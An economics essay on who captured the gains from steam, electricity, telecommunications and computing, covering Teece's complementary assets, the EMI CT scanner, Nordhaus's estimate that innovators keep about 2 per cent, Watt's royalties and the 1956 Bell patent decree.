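# Who gained from steam, electricity, telecommunications and computing, and what that implies for AI

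## What a complementary asset is and how it divides the gains

A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. This is the usual definition, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in 1995. A better engine or chip makes research more productive in the industries that buy it, and their new products in turn encourage engine or chip makers to improve the technology further. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat this loop as what separates general-purpose technologies from other useful ones.

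Steam, electricity, telecommunications and computing are the usual examples of general purpose technologies. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its largest effect after 1850, once high-pressure engines spread. The first commercial telegraph lines opened around 1840, Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and commercial cellular networks began around 1980. Jovanovic and Rousseau, in *General Purpose Technologies*, date American electrification from 1894 to 1930 and the era of information technology from 1971 onward. Agrawal and colleagues assume for their analysis that AI is also a general purpose technology, but call the question open.

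Some economists doubt that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. The historian Alexander Field has pointed out that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and small effects. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the use of electricity in American, British, French, German and Japanese manufacturing and found no general boost to productivity from its spread. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that felt-tipped pens have many close substitutes, which a real general-purpose technology does not, and that such a technology need not cause a surge in productivity. We can ask who gained from steam or electricity whether or not the category is useful.

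### Who can receive the gains

At least seven groups can share the gains from a new technology. Inventors collect royalties, or profits if they make the product themselves. Equipment makers earn profits on the engines, motors or computers they build. If the technology needs some scarce input, such as a patent, a coal seam or a telephone network, the owner of that input can charge more for it. Firms that adopt the technology early have lower costs than their rivals for a while. Landowners gain when the technology makes their land more useful. Workers gain when it makes their skills scarcer, but lose when it does their work for less. Consumers get cheaper or better goods.

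Rent is income above what is needed to keep an input in its present use. A landowner can earn rent, but so can a patent holder or an engineer whom every factory wants to hire. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid for a thing minus what they did pay. It is easy to overlook because it never appears in anyone's accounts, but it can be by far the largest share of the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created.

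The cotton gin shows that the gains from an invention can go to people other than the inventor. Eli Whitney patented it in 1794, then spent the profits on lawsuits against infringers. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) recounts the economist Jack Hirshleifer's suggestion that Whitney could have made more money by buying cotton land, since he knew before almost anybody else that the gin would make cotton cheaper and the land more expensive.

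### Teece's argument

David Teece, an economist at Berkeley, published an article in 1986 on why firms that pioneer a product often lose to firms that copy it. Royal Crown was the first company to sell cola in a can and the first to sell diet cola, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business. Teece's explanation in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the article, has three parts.

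The first is appropriability, meaning how far an innovator can stop others copying the innovation. This depends partly on law and partly on the technology itself. Written knowledge leaks more easily than know-how that one person has to demonstrate to another. A trade secret works only if the firm can sell the product without revealing the secret, as the makers of Coca-Cola syrup can. Teece puts the simplex algorithm at the other extreme, since anyone who has read about this mathematical method for solving planning problems can use it. Patents protect new chemical products and simple mechanical inventions fairly well, but competitors can invent around many other patents at modest cost, and patents are especially weak for production processes. Teece considers strong protection the exception.

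The second part concerns timing. Early in an industry's life, firms compete by offering different designs, built in small numbers with general-purpose tools. Eventually buyers settle on one design, or a narrow family of them. Teece's examples of such a dominant design are the Model T Ford, the Douglas DC-3 airliner and IBM's System/360 computer. Firms then compete mostly on price, so they invest in specialised machinery and distribution to lower unit costs. If copying is easy, the innovator may lose out at this point, because an imitator can modify the basic idea and end up owning the version that buyers settle on. De Havilland's Comet jet airliner entered commercial service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707, but the company had gone into production with a flawed design and could not switch to the one that won.

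The third part, the complementary asset, matters most for dividing the gains. A complementary asset is anything besides the invention itself that is needed to turn the invention into something people pay for, such as factories, sales forces, repair shops or compatible software. Teece sorts these assets by how the invention and the asset depend on each other.

- A generic asset needs no tailoring to the invention. Running shoes are the example: apart from the moulds for the soles, a manufacturer can use ordinary equipment.
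- A specialised asset involves dependence in one direction, so that the invention needs the asset and not the reverse, or the other way round. Container shipping needed trucks more than trucks needed containers, since a trucker can go back to a flatbed at low cost.
- A cospecialised asset involves dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, and those shops were of little use without rotary engines.

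If protection is strong and the complementary assets are generic, the innovator can license the invention and earn royalties, because many firms can make the product and all of them need the licence. Universal Oil Products did this with oil refining processes. If protection is strong but the assets are specialised, the innovator at least has time to build or buy them. If protection is weak and the assets are specialised, the innovator is in a weak position, because anyone can copy the invention but not the sales network or factory, and buyers need both. Teece writes that if established firms hold an airtight monopoly over the specialised assets, all of the profits could conceivably go to them. He quotes an industry participant on personal computers in the mid-1980s, when dozens of manufacturers were competing for limited shelf space in shops: "The point of distribution is where the profit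 and the power are."

### EMI's scanner

Teece's main example is the CT scanner, which takes X-ray readings from many angles and uses a computer to assemble them into a picture of a slice through the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it as an engineer at EMI, a British company that was mainly a record company with a side business in electronics. Doctors ran the first trials on patients in 1971, according to the Science Museum Group's *EMI CT Brain Scanner*, and EMI entered the American market in 1973. The scanner could show 300 or more shades of grey, compared with three to five in a conventional X-ray, and hospitals paid $300,000 and upward for one. By 1976 medical electronics brought in almost a fifth of EMI's pre-tax income. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business pushed EMI into a takeover by Thorn, another British firm. General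 Electric later bought what was left of the scanner business.

The EMI case shows all three parts of Teece's argument. *Playing leap-frog with Elephants* (Mitchell, 1991), a case study based on interviews with people at EMI and its competitors, reports that most rivals ignored EMI's patents, hoping that a court would strike them down or that they could settle. Courts later upheld some of the claims, and EMI continued to receive royalties. The design also kept changing, with four generations of scanner between 1972 and 1976. EMI introduced the first, and each of the other three came from a competitor new to the scanner market. By the third generation, scan times had fallen from five minutes to about five seconds.

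Manufacturers also had to sell and service their scanners. Hospitals had to train staff to use a scanner and needed it to keep working, and service contracts often earned the manufacturer more than sales did. Radiologists tended to have a long-standing supplier, so a hospital might buy from General Electric largely out of habit. General Electric also had the largest direct sales network for radiology in the United States, where EMI had only five sales and service staff at the end of 1974. In Japan, EMI sold through Toshiba and licensed it to manufacture the scanner, and by early 1978 Toshiba was developing its own scanner from the licensed design. Manufacturers that quit the market left hospitals with expensive machines that nobody could fix, which made buyers warier of any firm without a long record in imaging.

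EMI lost the American lead in 1976 to Technicare, a maker of nuclear imaging equipment, won it back in 1977 and lost it again in 1978. General Electric soon overtook both companies.

How much of this was due to complementary assets is harder to say than Teece's account suggests. EMI's managers made mistakes that had little to do with sales networks. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* describes EMI buying Blackpool Tower and a restaurant chain while its medical business went for some time without a full-time head. EMI's British engineers wanted to improve the cheaper second-generation machine while its American engineers worked on the third, and the two laboratories fought over money. New rules requiring approval for large hospital purchases shrank the market just as competition grew. Technicare took the lead without an established position among X-ray buyers. Syntex, Varian and Pfizer fit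 Teece's account better. They had designs licensed from universities, and Pfizer had plenty of money, but none had standing in the imaging market, and their scanners did not last either. That is roughly what one would expect if good technology was easier to get than complementary assets.

How firms divide the profits from an invention is a separate question from how much its users gain. In *Product Innovations, Price Indices and the (Mis)Measurement of Economic Performance*, Trajtenberg (1990) estimated that the real price of CT scanners fell by 55 per cent a year on average over their first decade, counting a better machine at the same price as a price cut. An ordinary price index shows a substantial increase over the same years. While manufacturers competed for profits, a very large gain went to hospitals and patients as consumer surplus.

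### Dividing a saving of 100

Suppose a cotton mill can save 100 a year by installing a new kind of engine that works only with another input, such as a licence or a special grade of coal. The 100 is what remains after covering the cost of supplying that input.

If one person owns the input and the mill has no alternative, the owner can charge up to 100 above cost, since the mill still comes out slightly ahead at 99. Nearly the whole saving then goes to the owner as rent. An input like this, which users cannot do without and few suppliers control, is called a bottleneck. The engine's inventor gets none of this rent unless the inventor also owns the input.

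Now suppose the mill could buy a substitute input at cost and save 60 with it. The mill can turn the owner down and still save 60, so the most the owner can charge is 40. The substitute moves 60 from the owner to the mill, even if the mill never buys it. Imperfect substitutes like this are common, even for technologies as important as electricity. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, point out that gas companies were still competing with electricity companies for household customers in the 1930s.

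If many suppliers sell the original input, they undercut one another until the price falls to cost. The mill then keeps the full 100, though perhaps not for long. When rival mills install the same engine, they cut the price of cloth to win orders until the saving has passed to their customers. This competition does not reduce what the owner of a bottleneck collects. When the substitute worth 60 is available, the owner still collects 40 from every mill, and the mills' 60 goes to people who buy cloth.

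Real owners usually earn less than this, because they do not know what each customer would pay. Suppose a hundred mills have savings spread evenly between 0 and 100 and no substitute, and the owner has to charge them all the same price. The owner earns the most by charging 50. Half the mills buy, so the owner collects 2,500 and those mills keep about 1,250 between them. The other fifty mills keep their old engines, so another 1,250 of possible savings is lost.

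The outcome is worse if two different people each own an input that the engine needs, such as a patent and a fuel. Each sets a price without considering how it reduces the other's sales. With the same hundred mills, each owner charges about 33, so the mills face a total price of 67 and only a third of them buy. The two owners together collect about 2,200, less than a single owner would, and the mills keep less than half as much as before. Teece takes this case from the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Cournot and applies it to modern products that need several firms' inputs, such as mobile phones.

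Teece argues that an inventor whose technology is useful everywhere is in a weak bargaining position. To exploit the invention alone, a firm would need complementary assets in dozens of industries. Its customers know it lacks them, so it can't credibly threaten to make the products itself if they refuse its terms. The British glassmaker Pilkington introduced the float process for making flat glass in 1959 and had strong patents on it. By 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75 per cent from those of the older method. Pilkington could not build plants all over the world, so it licensed the process for 6 per cent of revenue and gave each licensee its own territory. As a rough calculation, if glass that used to cost 100 to make now cost 25 and still sold for 100, Pilkington received 6 of the 75 saved. If competition had pushed the price down close to the new cost, it received less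 than 2. The difficulty should be greater for steam and electricity, which have a wider range of uses than float glass.

Broader evidence is limited. Kapoor and Teece's *Three Faces of Technology's Value Creation* (2021) describes a study by Alfonso Gambardella and colleagues of 7,290 patented inventions. The study gave preliminary support to the idea that Teece's original advice on when to license and when to build in-house is less relevant to inventions with many uses.

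To work out who gained from steam, electricity, telecommunications and computing, we need to know who controlled the scarce input, what users could have used instead, and how long the control lasted. The duration is easy to underrate. An owner who can charge the mill 100 a year for only ten years collects 1,000. If the engine saves 100 a year for a century, someone else gets the remaining 9,000.

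## How much of the gains innovators have kept

Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates that innovators in American businesses outside farming kept about 2 per cent of the gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits, or "extra profits", are what a firm earns from an innovation beyond a normal return on the money it invested and the risk it took. They are named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

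No company reports its extra profits, so Nordhaus had to infer them. If innovators keep most of the savings from new technology, profits should rise noticeably relative to costs when productivity grows fast. If competition quickly passes the savings on to buyers, prices will fall with costs and profit margins will hardly change.

### Working out the share

Suppose an industry makes a product for 100 and sells it for 100, and one firm finds a way to make it for 90. Nordhaus writes α for the fraction of the saving that the innovator keeps in the first year. If α is 0.07, the firm charges 90.70, so it keeps 0.70 of the saving and its customers get the other 9.30.

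The 0.70 then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the method or something better comes along. Nordhaus assumes that it shrinks at a constant rate, λ, while firms keep finding new savings. If productivity grows at a steady rate, h, extra profits settle at a constant fraction of costs, μ:

μ = αh / (λ − h)

If α is 0.07, λ is 0.20 and productivity grows 1.3 per cent a year, roughly what his results imply, then μ is 0.07 × 0.013 / 0.187, or 0.5 per cent. This means that firms on average charge 100.50 for something that costs 100 to make. If profits faded half as fast, at 10 per cent a year, firms would charge about 101.

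Nordhaus estimated α by comparing capital owners' income, as a share of total costs, with growth in multifactor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together), using data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He ran the comparison eight ways, some with annual figures and some with ten-year averages, and got values between 5.9 and 10.4 per cent, with a central estimate of 7 per cent. By these estimates, extra profits made up only 3.8 per cent of all corporate profits over the period.

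This method is rough. Profits and productivity both rise in booms, even without new inventions, and when Nordhaus tried to model year-to-year changes directly, he got nonsensical results. Some American productivity growth also came from foreign inventions, whose owners' profits don't appear in American data.

Nordhaus also could not estimate λ from the same data, so he assumed 20 per cent a year, which fits the rate at which owners stop renewing their patents. The estimate of α depends heavily on this choice. If profits fade at 10 per cent a year, α falls to between 1.5 and 5.2 per cent, and if they fade at 40 per cent, it rises to between 14 and 21 per cent. This is because the data mainly determine total extra profits, which could come from a small share that lasts or a large share that vanishes quickly. The total is fairly stable, at around half a per cent of output in most versions of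 the calculation. We can therefore be more confident that innovators kept little of the gains than about how quickly their profits faded.

An invention that saves users 100 a year indefinitely illustrates how 7 per cent becomes 2 per cent. The innovator keeps 7 a year at first, 2.6 after five years and less than 1 after ten. Over all future years, the innovator collects a total of 35, which users save in about four months.

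Money later is worth less than money today, so Nordhaus discounts future amounts at 10 per cent a year. He also assumes the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. The whole stream of savings is then worth 100 / 0.07 today, or about 1,430. The innovator's part is worth 7 / 0.27, or about 26, which is 1.8 per cent of the total. Nordhaus gives 2.2 per cent, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3. He does not print his formula, which is probably why this simple version comes out slightly lower.

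An innovator whose share stayed at 7 per cent would get 7 per cent of the total gains, but fading removes about three quarters of that. Fading would reduce a perfect monopolist's gains by the same proportion. An innovator who kept all the gains in the first year, and whose share then fell by 20 per cent a year, would end up with only 26 per cent of the total.

### What the estimate misses

The 2.2 per cent excludes normal returns on research, which may be considerably larger than the extra profits. If a drug company spends a billion dollars on research and earns just enough to justify the expense, its extra profits are zero, even though its shareholders and scientists have been paid. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) note that the United States spends about 2.7 per cent of GDP on research and development and that income per person grows by about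 1.8 per cent a year. If the research causes the growth, each year's spending buys a permanent 1.8 per cent gain. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that gain is worth 36 per cent of a year's GDP, or about 13 dollars for each dollar of research. A firm that recovered its costs with a normal return would get one of those 13 dollars, or nearly 8 per cent. Jones and Summers then adjust for slow adoption, the cost of new equipment and innovation outside formal research, all of which lower the return on each dollar, and still find large benefits.

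Nordhaus's method also does not distinguish inventors from owners of complementary assets. General Electric's profits from its sales network would count as income from capital, just as EMI's royalties would. The method leaves out other people's gains. Engineers whose skills become scarce get higher wages, which appear in the data as a cost. Gains on the cotton land that Whitney could have bought would fall under farming, which Nordhaus excludes because land makes up so much of its capital. So the other 98 per cent did not all go to consumers. Nordhaus thinks most of it did, which is plausible, but he measured only profits.

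The share of gains that innovators keep also varies widely between industries. Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial fraction of a new product's value while its patent lasts, whereas farming productivity has grown very fast without making farmers or tractor makers especially profitable. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), who surveyed more than a hundred manufacturing industries, cite research that found aircraft and semiconductor firms gained an advantage from being first and from production experience. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) repeated his analysis for major industries and again concluded that producers had captured only a tiny fraction of the benefits.

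The data stop in 2001. Many American industries have become more concentrated since the 1980s. According to The News International's *US turns to AI productivity as worker income share hits record low* (2026), the labour share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers) is down to 52.8 per cent, while corporate margins have reached a record 14.9 per cent of GDP. Those margins include profits unrelated to innovation, so we can't use them to update the 2.2 per cent, but they are a reason to doubt that it still holds everywhere. It may hold in some new markets, since Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, expect competition to leave consumers with a large share of the gains from AI services.

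### Small shares and large fortunes

Innovators keep only 2 per cent of the gains from new technology, but those gains are so large that some innovators are among the richest people in history. Fortune (2026) reports that 29 people now have more than $50 billion each. The American economy produces about $32.5 trillion a year. If innovation raises that by 1 per cent, the gain is $325 billion a year, and the whole future stream is worth about $4.6 trillion at Nordhaus's discount and growth rates. Innovators would keep around $100 billion of it, and the next year's innovations would bring them another $100 billion.

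That money is also spread very unevenly. Most attempts at innovation earn little or nothing, so a few people can receive most of the total. Some of them profit at the expense of rival firms. When a firm innovates in the models in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026), lost output accounts for more than half of the fall in its rivals' profits. One firm's gain and another's loss largely cancel out in Nordhaus's economy-wide figures, but the winning firm's founder can still get rich.

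The average share of the gains that innovators kept, 2.2 per cent, is a poor guide to any one person's share. Basis Point Insight's *The War on Billionaires Is Dangerous Nonsense* applies it to Jeff Bezos's fortune of $273 billion and infers that he created $12.7 trillion of value for everyone else. This doesn't follow, because Bezos's share could be much higher or lower than the average, and a fortune in company shares includes normal returns, any rents from market power, and investors' guesses about the future.

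Investors can greatly overestimate how much of the gains innovators will keep. Nordhaus imagines that in the late 1990s computing, software and communications made up 5 per cent of a $10 trillion economy, and that their productivity suddenly began to grow by 15 per cent a year. That would add about $75 billion of new benefits in the first year. If the companies could keep 90 per cent of such gains, their market value should rise by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep 7 per cent, it should rise by $410 billion. Nordhaus calls the investors' mistake the alchemist fallacy, because an alchemist who learned to make gold cheaply would soon drive down its price.

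### When the gains arrived

Nordhaus's calculation treats each saving as if it arrived in full on the first day, but general-purpose technologies have usually taken much longer to deliver their full savings. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured how long British steam power took, using growth accounting, which splits growth in output per worker into contributions from different sources.

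Crafts counts two contributions from steam to growth. First, steam horsepower per industrial worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year between 1870 and 1910. Income from the engines was about 2.2 per cent of national income, and multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.09 percentage points a year. Second, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had 9.66 million horsepower in 1910, so it saved £37.7 million, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Economists call this the social saving, meaning the extra cost of doing the same work with the older technology. Spread over forty years, it adds 0.05 percentage points a year, for a total of 0.14.

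Crafts made similar calculations for steam railways and steamships. The table gives the contributions to yearly growth in British output per worker, in percentage points.

| Period | Engines in industry | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
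| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's best period ran from about 80 to about 100 years after Watt's patent. Until 1830 steam did no more of Britain's work than water did, and steam engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of the capital stock. Earlier engines had needed 30 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. Watt's needed 12.5, which was still too much for many uses. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the century and to 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Cornish tin mines adopted them early because coal was so expensive there, but they did not pay in textile mills until engineers developed a better boiler in the 1840s. Early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo.

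The economic historian Robert Fogel's reasoning supports counting only the second contribution, the fall in costs. He argued that without a new technology, investors would have put their money into something else and earned the same normal return. On that view, steam's contribution after 1850 is about half as large, but the timing is the same. Crafts leaves out wider effects, such as factories reorganising to take advantage of smoother power, and thinks including them would make the late gains even larger compared with the early ones.

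Electricity was faster, and its largest effect on American growth came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimates that electrical equipment and cheaper power directly contributed only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth even in that decade. Factories that redesigned production around individual electric motors contributed more, adding about 2.4 points a year to manufacturing productivity growth, or roughly 0.7 points for the economy as a whole.

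Computing and communications equipment added about 0.7 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did in Britain, and about 1.8 points a year between 1996 and 2001. Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and have no comparable adjustment for steam engines, but Crafts estimates that this accounts for only about 0.2 points of the difference in 1974–1990. The surge came about 25 years after the microprocessor appeared in 1971, but more than 40 years after the first business computers of the early 1950s, which is about the same lag as for electricity. Steam was clearly the slowest of the three, but whether lags have kept getting shorter depends on which starting date we use for computing. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, suggests that AI may raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, though Carollo,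 Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that its effect on aggregate productivity still appears small.

These delays further shrink the first inventors' share. At Nordhaus's rate, an innovator who starts with 7 per cent of the savings keeps only 0.05 per cent of them after 25 years. Watt's patent expired in 1800. If we multiply each total in the table by the number of years it covers, less than 2 per cent of steam's contribution to growth up to 1910 came before then.

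Later inventors could still hope to profit for a few years each from the boilers, valves and steel hulls that made the later gains possible. Owners of land or railway lines were in a better position because their control did not expire. Railway profits rose from 0.6 per cent of British GDP in 1830–1850 to 2.7 per cent in 1870–1910, although much of this was an ordinary return on the very large sums investors had spent building the lines.

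## Patents and shared designs: Watt's steam engine and Bell Labs

James Watt's patent on his steam engine lasted 31 years. During that time, he and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, collected a far larger share of the savings from their engines than the 7 per cent Nordhaus estimates an average innovator collects in the first year.

Their first important customers were the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in the far south-west of England. The mines flooded, and the coal to pump them out had to come from Wales by sea. Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine of 1712 burned a lot of coal because every stroke heated the cylinder with steam and then cooled it. Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel, the condenser, so the cylinder could stay hot.

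### A third of the coal saved

Boulton and Watt provided drawings for their engines, supervised the construction and supplied a few important parts, such as valves, at cost, as Nuvolari explains in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001). A mine that ordered an engine bought everything else and built the engine house. It also paid a yearly royalty for the use of the patent, equal to one third of the value of the coal the engine saved compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work.

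Engineers measured an engine's fuel economy by its duty, the number of pounds of water it could lift one foot by burning a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. The best Newcomen engines had a duty of 7 to 10 million. Watt's pumping engine reached 18 million at first and later 26 million.

A mine that burned 100 tons of coal in a Newcomen engine with a duty of 9 million would need 100 × 9/26, or about 35 tons, in a Watt engine with a duty of 26 million. Of the 65 or so tons saved, the mine would pay Boulton and Watt the value of a third, just under 22 tons, and keep the value of nearly 44. Its combined bill for coal and royalty would fall from the value of 100 tons to about 56, although it would also have to pay for the engine. At a duty of 18 million, the royalty would have been worth only about 17 tons, so Boulton and Watt earned more when they improved the design.

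Boulton and Watt charged each mine according to how much it saved, so a mine that saved only a little could still gain. A single price, as in the cotton-mill example, would have driven such mines away.

To set the royalty, Watt had to estimate how much coal a Newcomen engine would have burned in place of his own. *Engine Dues*, a reconstruction from the firm's papers, describes how he did this for the Hallamanin mine in 1778. He took the coal consumption of three Newcomen engines at another mine, adjusted it for cylinder size and stroke speed, and calculated that an equivalent engine at Hallamanin would burn about 2,500 bushels in 30 days. A counter on the new engine recorded its actual strokes, and the estimate rose or fell accordingly. *Engine Dues* puts the royalty at roughly £65 a year, but its arithmetic implies a coal saving of only 15 per cent, so the royalty figure may be much too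 low.

The mines accepted these terms readily at first but later resented them. They owed the most in winter, when they pumped the most water but produced the least ore. They also did not know how much they owed until payment was due. Boulton and Watt tried basing the charge on the engine's dimensions and eventually moved to fixed annual sums. The mines often disputed those too, especially after a large copper mine in Anglesey pushed down the price of copper.

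### How Boulton and Watt kept control

An Act of Parliament extended Watt's 1769 patent to 1800. The patent covered the separate condenser, but Watt claimed in a newspaper notice that it also covered cylinders with closed tops, pistons pushed by steam instead of air, air pumps, and pistons sealed with oil or grease. Nuvolari points out in *Collective Inventions* that an engineer could hardly improve on Newcomen's design without using at least one of these.

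Jonathan Hornblower, a Cornish engineer, patented an engine in 1781 that used the same steam in two cylinders, one after the other. After some years of experiment it performed about as well as Watt's, but only with a separate condenser, which Boulton and Watt refused to license. Hornblower's patent would expire in 1795, five years before Watt's, so he asked Parliament for an extension that would give him some years of protection after Watt's patent ended. Boulton and Watt opposed the extension, and Parliament refused it.

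Hornblower went on building engines for Cornish mines anyway. Another engineer, Edward Bull, built simplified copies of Watt's engine, and mines bought these "pirate" engines to escape the royalty. Boulton and Watt sued Bull first because his was the clearer case of copying. Bull argued that Watt had not described the invention properly in the patent. In 1799 the courts upheld the patent. Boulton and Watt then sent injunctions to all the other users of pirate engines they could identify, and all of them settled.

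If the mines could have bought Hornblower's engine freely, Boulton and Watt would have had to cut their royalty, perhaps to very little. Their control therefore depended on the courts, and it ended when the patent expired in 1800. Cornish mines had bought 49 pumping engines from the firm since 1777, but they ordered no more from it after that. By then the firm's main business was engines for factories.

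### The Cornish engine reports

Cornish engines did not improve straight away. Once the mines no longer had a royalty to pay, they neglected their engines for about a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the performance and technical details of the county's pumping engines, to find out which designs worked best and to make engineers compete. They chose Joel Lean, a respected mine manager, to compile it, and it became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*.

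In 1812 the engineer Richard Trevithick built an engine at the Wheal Prosper mine that used high-pressure steam and let it expand in the cylinder. He did not patent the design, and it became the standard Cornish engine. The engineer William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines, reported in 1844 that since 1821 average duty had risen from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to more than 100 million. At a duty of 50 million, the mine that once burned 100 tons of coal in a Newcomen engine needed only 18 tons, and it owed no royalty on the design.

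The reports helped engineers who had no good theory of how a steam engine worked. For example, in 1839 the Lean family used their records to show that duty rose with the width of the cylinder up to about 80 inches and then fell. Mines increasingly chose larger engines, partly because their workings were getting deeper. Engineers elsewhere were sceptical of the reports. One calculated from the physics of the day that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and a Lancashire engineer called the Cornish figures "gross exaggerations". Some engineers may have cheated, since their reputations depended on the numbers, but the improvement was too large and lasted too long for cheating to explain most of it.

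Rival firms do not normally give each other their best designs, and Nuvolari attributes the Cornish mines' willingness to do so to how they were owned. Investors usually divided a mine into 64 shares and often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Landowners also gained, because better pumping made the ore in the ground more valuable and they took between a tenth and an eighteenth of the ore as rent. Engineers worked for the mines one job at a time, so a high published duty helped them win the next one.

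Engineers gained reputation from this system, but little money from their inventions. The mine owner John Taylor wrote in 1830 that since Boulton and Watt's time "no one who has improved our engines has reaped pecuniary reward". Arthur Woolf, who had patented a two-cylinder engine, tried in 1812 to charge Cornish mines a share of their fuel savings, as Boulton and Watt had. Most of the mines waited until his patent expired in 1818. He did not patent the better valve he invented in 1823. By Nuvolari's count in *Data for engineering design*, Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4 per cent before 1813, including Woolf's, to 0.9 per cent from 1813 to 1852, when Cornish engineers were building some of the most efficient engines in the world.

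We cannot attribute all of the rise in duty to the reports. Trevithick's engine arrived at almost the same time, and the fastest progress coincided with a copper mining boom that led mines to install many new engines. Sharing was also hard to reproduce elsewhere. People suggested similar reports for the textile districts without success, and an association of steam users founded in Manchester in 1855 attracted only a small portion of them.

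### Did Watt's patent delay steam power?

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, who argue against patents in general, suggest in a text published by Mises Daily that Watt's use of the legal system may have set back the industrial revolution by a decade or two. Their evidence, quoted in Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay*, is that firms built few steam engines while the patent lasted and that a burst of inventions followed its expiry. They infer that Watt's competitors had been waiting for the patent to expire.

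The economists George Selgin and John Turner argue in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) that Boldrin and Levine distort the historical record. According to Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), they hold that the law of the time did not allow patents on general ideas, so Watt's patent protected only his particular device, the condenser. In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011), they accept that high-pressure engines developed only after 1800, but they attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. They suggest that the patent may even have sped up the development of high-pressure steam by pushing Trevithick to look for an engine that avoided the patent.

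Accounts also differ on how Boulton and Watt behaved. Nuvolari says they used the patent to control the development of steam technology. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, a chapter that draws on new archive material, describes them as reluctant to go to court and ultimately willing to license. Both accounts could be partly right. Boulton and Watt let mines keep their pirate engines in return for payment, but they had much less reason to license a rival who was selling engines to their customers.

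The evidence seems to favour Selgin and Turner on the larger question. Cornish engines made little progress for a decade after the patent expired, so the patent can't have been the only obstacle. Hornblower's engine was about as economical as Watt's, so blocking it mainly deprived the mines of a cheaper supplier. Hornblower did discuss using high-pressure steam around 1785, and he might have got further if he had been free to experiment. But steam added so little to British growth before 1830 that delaying it could not have held back the early industrial revolution by much. The patent's effect on who received the savings is much clearer than its effect on the pace of invention.

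### The 1956 decree against Bell

Watt's patent is a single case, so it can't show how much patents in general hold back later inventors. A better test would compare many patents that suddenly became free to use with similar patents that did not, and an American antitrust case made this possible.

In the 1950s the Bell System, whose parent company was AT&T, controlled 98 per cent of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of local ones. Its telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which Bell owned, and Bell Labs did the research. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing Bell of shutting out other equipment makers, partly by refusing to license its patents. The Department of Defense relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied against breaking up the company.

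The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Bell kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license its existing patents free of charge. It could still charge reasonable royalties on later ones. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of a product's selling price, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in exchange.

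Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used citations to measure how many inventions built on Bell's. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if they are free to use. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents belonging to others. They matched each Bell patent with patents from the same technical field and year that had received the same number of citations up to 1949.

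Until 1954, other companies cited both groups at almost the same rate. Between 1955 and 1960, they cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17 per cent more than the 0.115 expected without the decree. The increase began a year before the decree, probably because Bell had proposed the licensing terms in 1954. The gap closed in 1960, about when the average patent in the sample expired.

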